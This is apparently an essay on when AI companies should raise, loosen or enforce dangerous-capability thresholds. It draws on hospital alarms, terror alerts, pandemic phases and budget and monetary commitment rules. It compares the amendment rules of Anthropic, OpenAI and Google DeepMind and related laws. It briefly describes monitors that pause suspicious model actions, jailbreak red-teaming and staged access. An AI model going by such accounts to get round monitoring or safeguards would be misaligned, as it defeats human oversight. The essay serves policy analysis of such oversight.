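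During the expansion, the hospital noticed that a fast heartbeat could set off two top-priority alarms, one for a high heart rate and one for tachycardia, the medical term for an abnormally fast heartbeat. Staff studied how the manufacturer defined tachycardia, collected data from ten units, identified the risks of a change, and took their proposal to several clinical committees. They then moved the tachycardia alarm to the lowest priority and kept the high heart rate alarm at the top. Top-priority alarms fell by 41%. The monitors still recorded every tachycardia alarm, so doctors and nurses could review them.

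The evidence on misses is weaker. The hospital said there had been no incident reports or emergency calls for cardiac arrest in these units since the pilot. That is encouraging, but staff can only report incidents they notice, and the hospital made the claim in its entry for an award. A count of dangerous heart rhythms that nobody responded to would be much better evidence.

### Terror alerts and pandemic phases

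The United States introduced a five-level, colour-coded terror alert in 2002. The government raised the national level to orange, the second highest, five times by the end of 2003 and lowered it within about a month each time. Later it became much less willing to change the level. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the alert had not changed for nearly five years, staying at orange for aviation and yellow for everything else.

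In 2009 the Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force, which reviewed the system for the government, concluded that the alert level "more easily moves up than comes down". It proposed that any raised alert should fall back within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. In the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the chairman explains that the burden would be on those who wanted to keep an alert in force. The task force also wanted the government to target alerts at particular places and industries, and to tell the public afterwards what had happened to the threat.

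The government adopted several of these ideas in 2011. In *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), the Department of Homeland Security promised alerts that would describe the threat, recommend precautions and carry an end date. Officials could extend an alert if they received new information or the threat changed significantly, according to the announcement reproduced in the City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*.

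But the new system also had a much higher threshold, and it produced no alerts for more than four years. DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* explains that no threat had reached the required level. During that time, a gunman attacked military facilities in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Federal News Network's *DHS rethinks the terror alert system it never used* reports that the department's head cited this attack as an example of a newer, harder-to-detect threat from people whom terrorist groups inspire but do not direct. The department then added a lower level, the bulletin, for general trends that did not justify an alert.

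End dates did not solve the problem of stale warnings either. In November 2016 DHS issued a new bulletin and said its basic assessment of the threat had not changed since June. Such renewals can be justified, but they can also become a habit. In 2026, by contrast, The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* reported that officials had not updated the advisory since the previous year, despite recent attacks. When alerts lapse by default, the public cannot tell whether the danger has passed or officials have stopped reviewing it.

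An end date makes more sense for a response to a terrorist plot, which police can break up, than for a response to an AI model's ability, which lasts as long as people can use the model. A company could reasonably let an emergency restriction expire once it has better safeguards. The safeguards' own end date should trigger a new test, and they should stay in place until the company has the result.

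The World Health Organization (WHO) had a different problem with its pandemic alerts, which were based on how far a virus had spread and ignored how severe it was. Under its old rules, as Medical Xpress (2013) describes them, WHO declared a pandemic once a virus was causing community outbreaks in at least two countries in one region and also in another region. The swine flu of 2009 did spread that widely, so the alarm was accurate, but spread turned out to be a poor guide to harm because relatively few people died.

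A review committee called WHO's pandemic definition and phases "needlessly complex" (Cheng, 2011, *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*). It also wanted WHO to assess severity. But its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, still warned that countries were ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. "We were lucky this time," he wrote in the preface to WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011).

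In 2013 WHO reduced its six pandemic phases to four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition (China Daily, *WHO updates pandemic influenza guidance*, 2013). The larger change was to separate the alarm from the response, which the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2013) summarises as "uncoupling of national actions from global phases". In its answers to common questions, WHO (2013) explains that each country should act on its own risk assessment, repeated as the outbreak develops, while taking the global assessment into account.

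WHO can now announce that a mild virus has spread around the world without signalling that every government should start its most expensive plan. But this also gives a government that would prefer to do nothing an easier excuse.

### When a higher threshold is justified

A company can still be right to raise a threshold, but it should first know why the earlier alarms were benign. Only one of the five possible explanations supports a higher threshold: the ability does not lead to the feared harm, or no longer does. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky (2024) suggests that if AI became very useful for fraud, the first incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection, which would limit the damage. A company could then have good evidence for raising its fraud threshold. This reasoning does not apply to dangers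 where the first serious incident could itself be catastrophic.

**Measuring misses is harder for AI companies than for weather forecasters.** Forecasters can identify a tornado they missed by the damage it leaves, but a dangerous model that nobody has misused looks much like a safe one. The company can partly solve this by running its most demanding test on models that score between the current threshold and the proposed one, because those are the models it would start to treat as safe.

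In the numerical example, 82 models fall in that band and four of them are dangerous. If the company thoroughly tested ten of the 82 at random, it would have a 41% chance of including at least one of the four. If it chose ten from all the models that the original test had cleared, its chance of including a dangerous one would be 2%. A real company has few enough models to test every one in the band, but clean results from two or three models would not prove much.

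**The company should also set the new level before it tests the next model.** Once it has the results, it knows what it would lose from a delay and which threshold would avoid one. NASA had this problem when it set the running-time limit for its turbine blades to match the earliest cracks. If a test exposes a real fault in the threshold, the company can correct it for future models while handling the current model under the old rule. This may cause one unnecessary delay.

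**Finally, the company should be able to reverse the change.** It can keep recording when models pass the old threshold, as Boston Medical Center did, and announce what finding would make it restore that threshold. A company can restrict a model on its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied. It should therefore require stronger evidence before raising a threshold for publishing or protecting weights.

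People may not reverse a change even when they can. American forecasters quickly changed their practice nationwide in 2012, but four years later they were still giving advance warning of only half of all tornadoes.

Boston Medical Center came close to meeting all these conditions when it changed the threshold for its tachycardia alarm. Staff knew that another alarm covered the same danger, agreed on the change beforehand, and kept a record that would let them reconsider, but their check for missed events was weaker. The 2012 change in tornado warnings met the conditions less well. The weather service measured misses carefully, but it was under pressure to reduce false alarms and had no evidence that the extra misses would be harmless.

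### Two-stage alarms

For most AI capability alarms, a more thorough test is a better first step than a higher threshold. The company runs a cheap test on every model and a more expensive one only when the cheap test can't rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's deep dives and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work roughly like this.

Karnofsky proposes that companies design the process around what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests of a dangerous ability that they could in principle run within a year or so. A limit eval for biology might require a model to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Tests that are easier to run should then measure skills a model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that passes the limit eval may still be unable to cause harm in the real world. But the company would have no practical way left to find out, so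 Karnofsky thinks it should act as though the danger may well be real.

A deeper test can reduce the total cost substantially. Suppose it costs a tenth as much as the full response and clears 90% of the safe models it examines. In the numerical example, the company would then respond fully to about 10 false alarms instead of 98. If a miss costs 100 units, the total cost would fall from 316 to about 239, provided the deeper test never cleared a dangerous model.

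That condition is hard to meet. If the deeper test wrongly cleared more than about 4% of the dangerous models it examined, the company would do better to skip it and respond to every alarm. A rushed or superficial deeper test therefore has much the same effect as a higher threshold, although it may look like extra caution.

Deeper tests also take time, so the company needs some protection while it waits. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and restricted its network access during the 25 days before the company confirmed the alarm. This is harder in biology, where stronger models had already appeared by the time Anthropic finished its laboratory trial. A company could set a deadline for the deeper test and begin the full response if it has no result by then. This would give the company a strong reason to finish the test and prevent it from using an unresolved alarm to justify partial measures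 indefinitely.

### Staged access

A company can also make its response less burdensome by giving different users different levels of access. When OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical for cyber, it planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work first, then widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

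The response to a suspicious action also depends on how the model is being used. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and let the model continue. If outside software is using the model directly, the task stops. The same alarm is therefore less disruptive when a person is available to check it, as it was for the nurses in Boston who could adjust an alarm once a colleague agreed.

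OpenAI expected the safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and planned to keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions and expand access. Starting with strict safeguards and loosening them gradually is sensible, because early mistakes mostly inconvenience legitimate users. If OpenAI had started with loose safeguards, it might have learned about its mistakes from an attack. Strict safeguards may still harm security, since defenders with restricted access may take longer to fix flaws.

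The first stage should also provide good evidence about false alarms, because testers will complain when the system blocks legitimate work. It will provide much less evidence about misses. The first testers are probably more trustworthy than the public, so a quiet first month would be weak evidence that wider access is safe, just as well-behaved contractors were weak evidence about Anthropic's unfiltered models. So before each expansion, OpenAI needs people to try to defeat the safeguards. It already employs such testers, rechecks whether old jailbreaks still fail, and runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate new ones.

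OpenAI's plan to reduce friction should meet the same conditions as a higher threshold. Before each change, the company could publish how much legitimate work the safeguards were stopping, how many forbidden requests were getting through, and what level of each would justify loosening. OpenAI's September announcement set no such levels. Without them, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company has learned that a safeguard is unnecessary or has merely given in to customer complaints.

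### Do graded responses let a company avoid ever stopping?

A critic could object that a company with many small steps available will never take the largest one. It can always order another test, narrow the release or add a monitor, and each looks reasonable when the alternative is to halt a valuable product. Astra gives the objection some support. OpenAI rated the model Critical, the highest level in its framework, yet released it 27 days after announcing the alarm and two days after confirming the rating. WHO runs a similar risk by separating alarms from national responses, because no single announcement now commits a government to anything.

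Graded responses can indeed hide a lack of resolve, but so can all-or-nothing rules. If every alarm requires a halt, staff have a strong reason to decide there is no alarm, which was one of Karnofsky's arguments against Anthropic's old pause commitment. Smaller steps make it easier to admit a danger early, when the evidence is still too weak to persuade anyone to halt.

Graded responses can also include stopping work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI held back its largest training run until new safety and security requirements were in place, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. These stops were limited, but work resumed when the company had met a condition, not just because time had passed.

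Karnofsky argues that if quick, cheap measures can remove most of a risk, a company should take them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. He reserves if-then commitments, with their promise to delay, for risks that may need difficult safeguards, such as security against skilled thieves. On this view, a company can stage access and add monitoring before it reaches the point of stopping, but it must still stop if those measures prove inadequate.

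This answers the objection only if the company has written down what would count as inadequate. Before the tests begin, an outsider should be able to name a result that would stop the company from releasing the model. OpenAI's framework partly passes this check. Anyone could have known in advance that a Critical rating would halt Astra's development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But nobody outside the company could have known what level of protection would let development resume, because OpenAI decided that after the alarm had gone off. To avoid the objection, a company that uses graded responses should set the standard for resuming development as carefully as it sets the threshold for halting it.

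## What helps a commitment survive pressure to loosen it?

Even if a company decides in advance when it will stop and when it will resume, it can still rewrite those standards once an alarm goes off. Economists have studied the same problem in governments that promise low inflation or balanced budgets. Their models suggest that a commitment works best if it allows exceptions but penalizes their use. Experience with real budget rules shows that the right penalty is hard to set.

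### Why a sincere promise may not last

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when someone announces it but not when they have to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a government that would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for the dams.

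The government has not been stupid or dishonest, and it has learned nothing new. It overlooks the effect of its later decision on what people did earlier. In symbols, let x₁ be what people do first and π₂ the policy that follows. When the time comes to choose π₂, x₁ has already happened, so the government treats it as fixed. But people chose x₁ by guessing π₂, so the best plan made at the start also takes account of

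(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (the total effect of x₁ on welfare)

The first factor in this product is how much people's early behaviour changes with the policy they expect. The plan stays best only if the product is zero.

The best-known application is inflation. A surprise rise in prices can lower unemployment, so a central bank that has promised stable prices is tempted to break its promise. Because workers and firms expect this, they raise wages and prices beforehand, so the country gets inflation without lower unemployment. *Monetary Policy without Commitment* (Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues) estimates that the welfare loss is large.

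A promise to pause AI development has the same structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains $150 million if others believe its promise, because rivals then make the same promise and regulators demand less. An alarm has an even chance of firing. If it fires, pausing would cost the company $200 million and spare it $80 million of expected damage, for a net cost of $120 million. A promise that others believe and the company keeps is therefore worth $90 million on average (150 − 0.5 × 120).

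Once the alarm fires, however, the company already has the $150 million, and it saves $120 million by not pausing. Rivals and regulators can work this out, so they never believe the promise, and it is worth nothing. The company would be better off facing a $130 million penalty for breaking the promise, because it would then pause, others would believe the promise, and it would never have to pay the penalty.

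Harmless alarms weaken this arrangement, so a penalty that is barely large enough at first will probably be too small later. If a run of them leads the company to halve its estimate of the damage a pause would spare it, to $40 million, the net cost of pausing rises to $160 million, which is more than the $130 million penalty.

### Exceptions that cost something

A penalty large enough to prevent every breach would also prevent the justified ones. The political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This keeps inflation low, but the bank does too little in a recession. The government keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would harm the government. In ordinary times that harm would outweigh the benefit, so the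 government leaves the banker alone. After an extreme shock the benefit would be greater, and the banker, knowing this, gives way. The bank therefore responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones, as *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* explains.

Let G be what the government would gain by overriding the banker, and c the cost of doing so. The government overrides only if

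G > c

If c is zero, the government has full discretion and nobody expects low inflation. If c is infinite, the banker never has to give way. Lohmann finds that some cost in between gives a better outcome on average than either extreme.

The pause example shows why. Suppose pausing would cost the company a net $2 billion in one alarm out of ten, perhaps because hospitals urgently need the model to fix software flaws that attackers are already using. The company can make an exception if it pays c, for instance by forfeiting a deposit. If it would do so in only one alarm out of ten, others value its promise at 90% of the full $150 million.

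| Cost of an exception (c) | When the company uses it | Average value of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Every alarm | $0 |
| $100 million | Every alarm | −$50 million |
| $300 million | Only the rare, very costly alarm | $66 million |
| $2.5 billion | Never | −$4 million |

The rigid promise is worth slightly less than no promise, so the company would not make it. A promise with an exception that costs too little is the worst option, because the company pays for the exception at every alarm and still nobody trusts the promise.

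In practice, nobody can set c, the cost of an override, so exactly. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, object that Lohmann's result requires a government able to choose both that cost and the banker's preferences. They also doubt that anyone can define the conditions that justify an override. For example, British law let the Treasury instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", but an opportunistic government could claim such circumstances whenever it wanted to.

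People's expectations can also make a well-chosen penalty for loosening a commitment fail. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) models a government with a fixed exchange rate and an escape clause, which lets it devalue the currency if it accepts a political penalty. He measures each outcome by how much more variable economic shocks would have to be to leave an ideally committed government equally badly off, so lower figures are better. In one example, the escape clause scores 26%, against 32% for full discretion and 41% for a rate that can never change.

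In another example, where lower scores are better, the escape clause can score 87% against the rigid rule's 100%. But the same clause, with the same political penalty, can also score 240% or 329%. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment and gives the government more reason to devalue. Similarly, if rivals expect an AI company to use its exception, they could keep developing their own models, which would put the company at a greater disadvantage if it paused and make the exception more tempting.

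*Monetary Policy Strategies* (Flood and Isard, 1988) favours combining some discretion with a simple rule that anyone can verify, particularly when major shocks are rare and waiting until policymakers fully understand them is harmful. This is a good argument for exceptions that outsiders can predict.

### The deficit targets that Congress missed

In 1985 the US Congress tried to commit itself to balancing the federal budget within six years. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, named after three senators, set a deficit limit that fell each year. If the forecast deficit was too high, the president had to order automatic spending cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. One of the senators later explained that the threat of cuts was supposed to force a compromise, and that nobody wanted them to happen.

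The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) lists the original targets and the ones Congress substituted two years later.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $171.9 billion | |
| 1987 | $144 billion | |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion |
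| 1991 | 0 | $64 billion |
| 1992 | | $28 billion |
| 1993 | | 0 |

Congress had a legitimate reason to reopen the law in 1987, because the Supreme Court had struck down the procedure for ordering the cuts. But it also relaxed the targets, and the new ones required almost no progress in the first two years. President Reagan signed the change on 29 September 1987, two days before the 1988 fiscal year began.

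Automatic cuts did take effect in the first year. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, explains that lawmakers accepted them largely because they knew the size of the cuts when they passed the act. Later targets would have required much more painful choices. Actual deficits kept exceeding the targets, even though Congress also used one-off measures such as selling assets. *Federal Budget Rules* (Auerbach, 2008) cites an estimate that such measures made up half of the deficit reduction in this period. A recession began in the summer of 1990. Staying on target would have required enormous cuts, and that autumn Congress and President George H. W. Bush scrapped the targets.

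All three of the likely weaknesses contributed. The targets were out of reach, the penalty had grown too large to use, and a simple majority could repeal the whole scheme. The act had an escape clause that let Congress suspend the targets in a war or recession, but a clause like that is useful for temporary setbacks, not when lawmakers have no plan for reaching the targets.

The more modest replacement, the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, capped the spending that Congress sets each year and required lawmakers to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. If the deficit grew because of a recession, nobody had broken the rule. This was sensible because Congress controls its own laws much better than it controls the economy. An AI company could similarly promise particular tests and safeguards, which it controls, in addition to a level of risk, which it can only estimate.

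The new rules held until the budget moved into surplus in 1998. In 1999 Congress exempted a huge amount of spending from the caps by labelling it "emergency", although much of it had little to do with emergencies. Lawmakers then raised the caps to match what they were spending, and in 2001 they passed a large tax cut without offsetting it. The first law failed because keeping it became too painful, whereas the second failed when the danger seemed to have passed. A run of harmless alarms creates the same kind of pressure as the second case.

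Researchers disagree about whether either law achieved much. Auerbach finds signs that the rules changed how Congress spent money and perhaps reduced deficits, though he considers the second conclusion highly tentative. Lutz and Follette (2012), in *Fiscal Rules, What Does the American Experience Tell Us?*, found no evidence that the federal rules affected the size of deficits. Nearly all American states must balance their budgets every year, and states respond to shortfalls quickly and sharply.

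Auerbach also explains how a rule could work even though a majority can repeal it at any time. Each legislator may prefer low spending overall but still push for local projects, knowing that everyone else will. Under a shared cap, funding one project leaves less for the others, so the demands partly cancel out. Product teams in an AI company may similarly want exceptions for their own models while preferring that the company as a whole keep its commitments.

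### France, Germany and the European limit

Members of the European Union promised to keep their annual deficits within 3% of economic output. Euro countries that persistently broke the limit could, after a series of warnings, be fined up to 0.5% of output. By 2003 both France and Germany had exceeded the limit. That November the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended moving them a step closer to a fine, but the decision belonged to the member countries' finance ministers, who put the proceedings on hold.

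The ministers were judging their colleagues, and several could expect to be in the same position one day. The two countries could vote on each other's cases, though not on their own. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the ministers had no right to suspend the procedure in the way they did, but it could not make them adopt the Commission's recommendations.

In 2005 the governments rewrote the rules, keeping the 3% limit but allowing longer deadlines and more excuses. A "severe" downturn, which could excuse a breach, had normally meant a fall in output of at least 2% in a year. Under the new rules, any annual fall could qualify, and so could a long period of very slow growth.

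The 3% limit was much easier to reach than a balanced budget, so unreachable targets were not the main problem here. Self-enforcement mattered more, and so did the penalty, because a fine makes a country's deficit worse. Later experience supports the point about the penalty, since nobody was willing to impose a fine even after fines became harder for ministers to block. In 2011 the EU changed the voting so that a recommended fine would stand unless a large majority of ministers rejected it. But when Spain and Portugal became liable for fines in 2016, the Commission itself recommended setting them at zero.

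A company that threatens to halt all its work at any breach may have the same trouble. Smaller penalties that take effect each time, such as losing a deposit or delaying one product by a month, are probably more believable.

### Which design features help?

Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also want the rules to be slow to change except in emergencies, and suggest that new budget and monetary rules take effect only after two years. A delay removes much of the temptation to loosen a rule, because the change would come too late to relieve the present difficulty. It would have stopped Congress from raising the 1988 deficit target two days before the fiscal year began.

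A two-year delay is far too long for AI, but the delay only has to extend past the decision that might tempt the company to loosen its commitment. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing the alarm. Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. With a 90-day delay, Anthropic would have had to postpone the release or admit that it wasn't meeting the standard. The case for a delay follows directly from the theory but has little evidence from practice, since neither American deficit law included one.

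**Requiring consent from someone who loses nothing by stopping** has more support. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* finds that the larger a government's credibility problem, the more independence it should give its central bank. The European ministers illustrate the risk of requiring consent from people who share an interest in leniency. Moving the decision elsewhere only partly solves the problem, because the new enforcer may also be tempted to be lenient, as the Commission was in 2016.

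Mihov and Sibert suggest a committee whose members serve overlapping terms. In their model, new members who want to loosen policy hold back at first to build a reputation for toughness, but they still act when a shock is large enough. The result resembles Lohmann's, but nobody has to work out how hard an override should be. The model assumes that some members really are tough, since otherwise there would be no reputation to build.

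An outsider who loses nothing from a pause may also be too willing to order one. Lohmann's model suggests letting the company overrule the outsider but penalizing it for doing so. The company might have to publish the disagreement and give up part of its executives' bonuses.

**Reviews on fixed dates** stop a company from reopening a threshold just when it becomes inconvenient. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings set a strict timetable, with official forecasts in August and final cuts in October. This kept the question in front of Congress every year, but it also let lawmakers plan around the dates by delaying spending until after the period the forecast covered. An AI company could also schedule an important test just after a review. It therefore needs unscheduled reviews as well, for when new evidence shows that the danger is greater.

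If the company misses a review, the old threshold should stay in force rather than expire. The 1990 rules originally ran for five years. Congress renewed them in 1993 and 1997 but let them lapse in 2002.

A commitment can be made **easier to tighten than to loosen**, as the US Senate did with its ten-year budget rule in 1993. If any senator objected, a bill that broke the rule needed 60 of 100 votes, but a bill that cut the deficit did not. A 60-vote requirement did not stop the 2001 tax cuts, but it made them temporary. A related Senate rule was against increasing deficits in the more distant future, and the cuts' supporters might not have found 60 votes, so they limited the cuts to ten years.

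Under this asymmetry, a company may avoid adopting a stricter rule because it knows it can hardly ever undo one, and a mistaken rule may last for years. Good evidence, such as a realistic trial showing that the feared ability does not lead to harm, should therefore be enough to meet the higher standard for loosening a rule.

The 2001 tax cuts also tested **automatic return after an exception**. The old tax rates were due to return in 2011. In December 2010 Congress postponed this for two years, and in January 2013 it made most of the cuts permanent. By then people had grown used to the lower rates, and going back to the old ones would have felt like a tax rise. Automatic return is still useful, because it forces someone to defend each extension in public. It should work better if a company also limits the number of extensions and keeps the old safeguards ready to switch back on.

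### Can a commitment be too strict to survive?

The record of Gramm-Rudman-Hollings supports a serious argument against most of these features. A company that cannot bend a rule may abandon it, which leaves less protection than a looser rule would have given. Strictness can also prevent a commitment from being made at all. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) argues that the consequences of breaking a strong promise are a key reason policymakers avoid making one. Anthropic may have shown the same caution when it replaced its pause commitment before having to use it.

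The argument is right about rules that demand what nobody can deliver. A company should not promise security that it has no plan to achieve, even if that security would be desirable. But the argument is less convincing as a case for loose rules in general. Congress replaced its impossible targets with more realistic limits as part of a law that did reduce the deficit, so the first rule led to something useful even though it collapsed. The more flexible rules also collapsed eventually, because lawmakers no longer saw the need for them.

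A company can reduce the danger by deciding beforehand what it will do if it cannot keep its main promise. If it will not pause development, for example, it might still have to withhold the model from public release and admit outside inspectors. The fallback must not depend on a fresh decision by the people under pressure. Congress wrote a fallback into its 1985 deficit law in case the courts struck down the automatic spending cuts. But that fallback relied on a committee of members of Congress, and after the Supreme Court's ruling there was no automatic enforcement until Congress passed another law in 1987.

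The comparison with government deficit rules has limits. People can roughly agree on the size of a deficit, but an AI company may spend months unable to say whether a model has crossed a threshold. That gives the company much more room to avoid a rule without formally changing it, so a slow amendment process will not help if the same managers decide whether the alarm has fired. A government can also make up for a missed deficit target in a later year, while a company that wrongly makes an exception for a dangerous model may be unable to undo the harm. This is a reason to make exceptions more burdensome than the economic models would suggest.

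Competition makes an AI company's promise harder to keep than a government's, because a company that pauses may lose customers and staff to one that does not. Congress has no such competitor when it balances the budget. But others can hold a company to its promise more easily than they can hold Congress to its own. Congress could repeal its deficit laws because only a constitutional amendment could have held it to them. A company can sign a contract that a court will enforce, and a government can turn the company's promise into a legal duty that the company cannot repeal.

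## Who may change an AI safety threshold, and what must they disclose?

At the leading AI companies, the executives who would have to delay a product after an alarm also have most of the power to change the threshold that triggered the alarm. None of the three companies has to announce a change before it takes effect, or show that the danger has fallen. California requires companies to publish a reason within 30 days of the change. Only the European Union's rules give a regulator clear grounds to object to a weaker framework.

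### The amendment rules

OpenAI needs two columns because its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, has different amendment rules from its Preparedness Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified; Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals | Safety Advisory Group, executives and several named officers | Not specified |
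| Who approves | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Legal team oversees; two board-level bodies see material changes | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |
| Notice | On or before the day of the change | None specified | Up to 30 days afterwards | None specified |
| Reasons and evidence | A changelog of differences | None specified | A justification for material changes | None specified |
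| Outside review of the change | None required | None required | None required | None required |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can propose a higher threshold. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving it, but does not need the Trust's agreement. A higher threshold could be proposed, approved and in force within a day.

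OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has even less power to delay a change to the Preparedness Framework. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". The board's power to reverse a decision is a real check, but only if directors choose to use it.

Google DeepMind's decision-makers are the hardest to identify. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, criticises the company for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. It adds that the April 2026 version was the first published without a press release.

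None of these rules makes it harder to loosen a threshold than to tighten one. Anthropic's policy comes closest, with a promise to "strive to avoid" making a goal in the company's public safety roadmap less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve it. Anthropic has made no such promise about its capability thresholds.

### Changing a threshold without amending it

A company can often avoid the amendment rules by deciding that an alarm was false or by slightly reinterpreting a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive also decide whether a Risk Report is good enough and whether a model can go ahead. The board and the Trust normally see the report after they have decided.

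OpenAI's leadership likewise has the final say. Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold when it responds to an alarm, and its framework doesn't require it to disclose the change outside the company. None of the three companies needs an outsider's agreement to dismiss an alarm.

Anthropic's November alarm over automated research shows that whether a company must get an outside review can depend on its own interpretation. Anthropic must get one for any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves important information out of the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. On 9 November, as Zinner notes, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. It based its announcement to investors the next day on its overall progress and on future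 models.

Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold but has no highly capable model yet, so the duty to get an outside review has not begun. It has not made this argument, and it told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. The Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide whether the duty has begun, if the question arises. The public might also have missed the alarm, because Zinner found it only in an amended share prospectus and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

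### When a rival is less careful

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards without claiming that an alarm was false. The company accepts that the danger is real but argues that a rival has already created it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises when the company may relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, then judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and then announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

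Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts and a rival's stop only 20%. OpenAI could drop to 21% and still be more protective than the rival, so the main limit on relaxing its safeguards has to be the judgement about overall risk. If the two models are equally capable, that judgement may not limit OpenAI much either, because attackers can already use the less protected model. If OpenAI's model is more capable, attackers would have a reason to switch to it, and relaxing its safeguards could add a lot of risk.

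Two models can both be rated High and still differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker. The clause therefore depends on a careful comparison of the models, which OpenAI can make without an outside check.

Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group should consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness can therefore also influence an ordinary decision, without OpenAI formally relaxing a requirement or announcing anything.

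Anthropic's competitor commitments work in the opposite direction, because they describe when the company will delay. Two situations would oblige it to do so:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
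- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** There is strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic would cancel both commitments. That may well be the most likely situation, and it is also the one where competitive pressure is greatest.

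The standard of evidence also matters. Doubt about a model led to more caution under the "cannot rule out" standard, but here doubt about rivals leaves Anthropic with no duty to delay. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can still choose to pause, as it did with general releases in November.

Anthropic has a stricter procedure when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The Risk Report must compare the company's models and safeguards with those of its rivals and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must both approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

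This gives the Trust a veto that it lacks over changes to the policy itself. An executive who expected the Trust to reject a marginal-risk argument would find it easier to get a higher threshold approved, because the board can approve one over the Trust's objections. Anthropic probably did not intend this, but the Trust has less power over policy changes even though they last longer.

Google DeepMind promises the least. When it assesses the risk of misuse, it can count the weak safeguards of similar public models in favour of a release. It does not have to announce this, seek extra approval or stay more protective than the other developer. For its AI research thresholds, its listed factors for judging a release's safeguards do not include rivals' models. But it can accept its protection of model weights as adequate if that protection matches what other developers do for similar models.

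### What the law requires

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The two state laws mostly require a company to publish and follow its own rules, but let the company decide how strict those rules are.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

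A company breaks this law if it ignores its threshold, but not if it raises the threshold first. The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision of the company in the earlier example, where keeping a promise to pause cost it a net $120 million.

**New York's RAISE Act**, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law, including in how companies must explain changes to their frameworks. The bill that legislators originally passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies could not have changed that limit by rewriting their own frameworks, but the final law omitted the ban.

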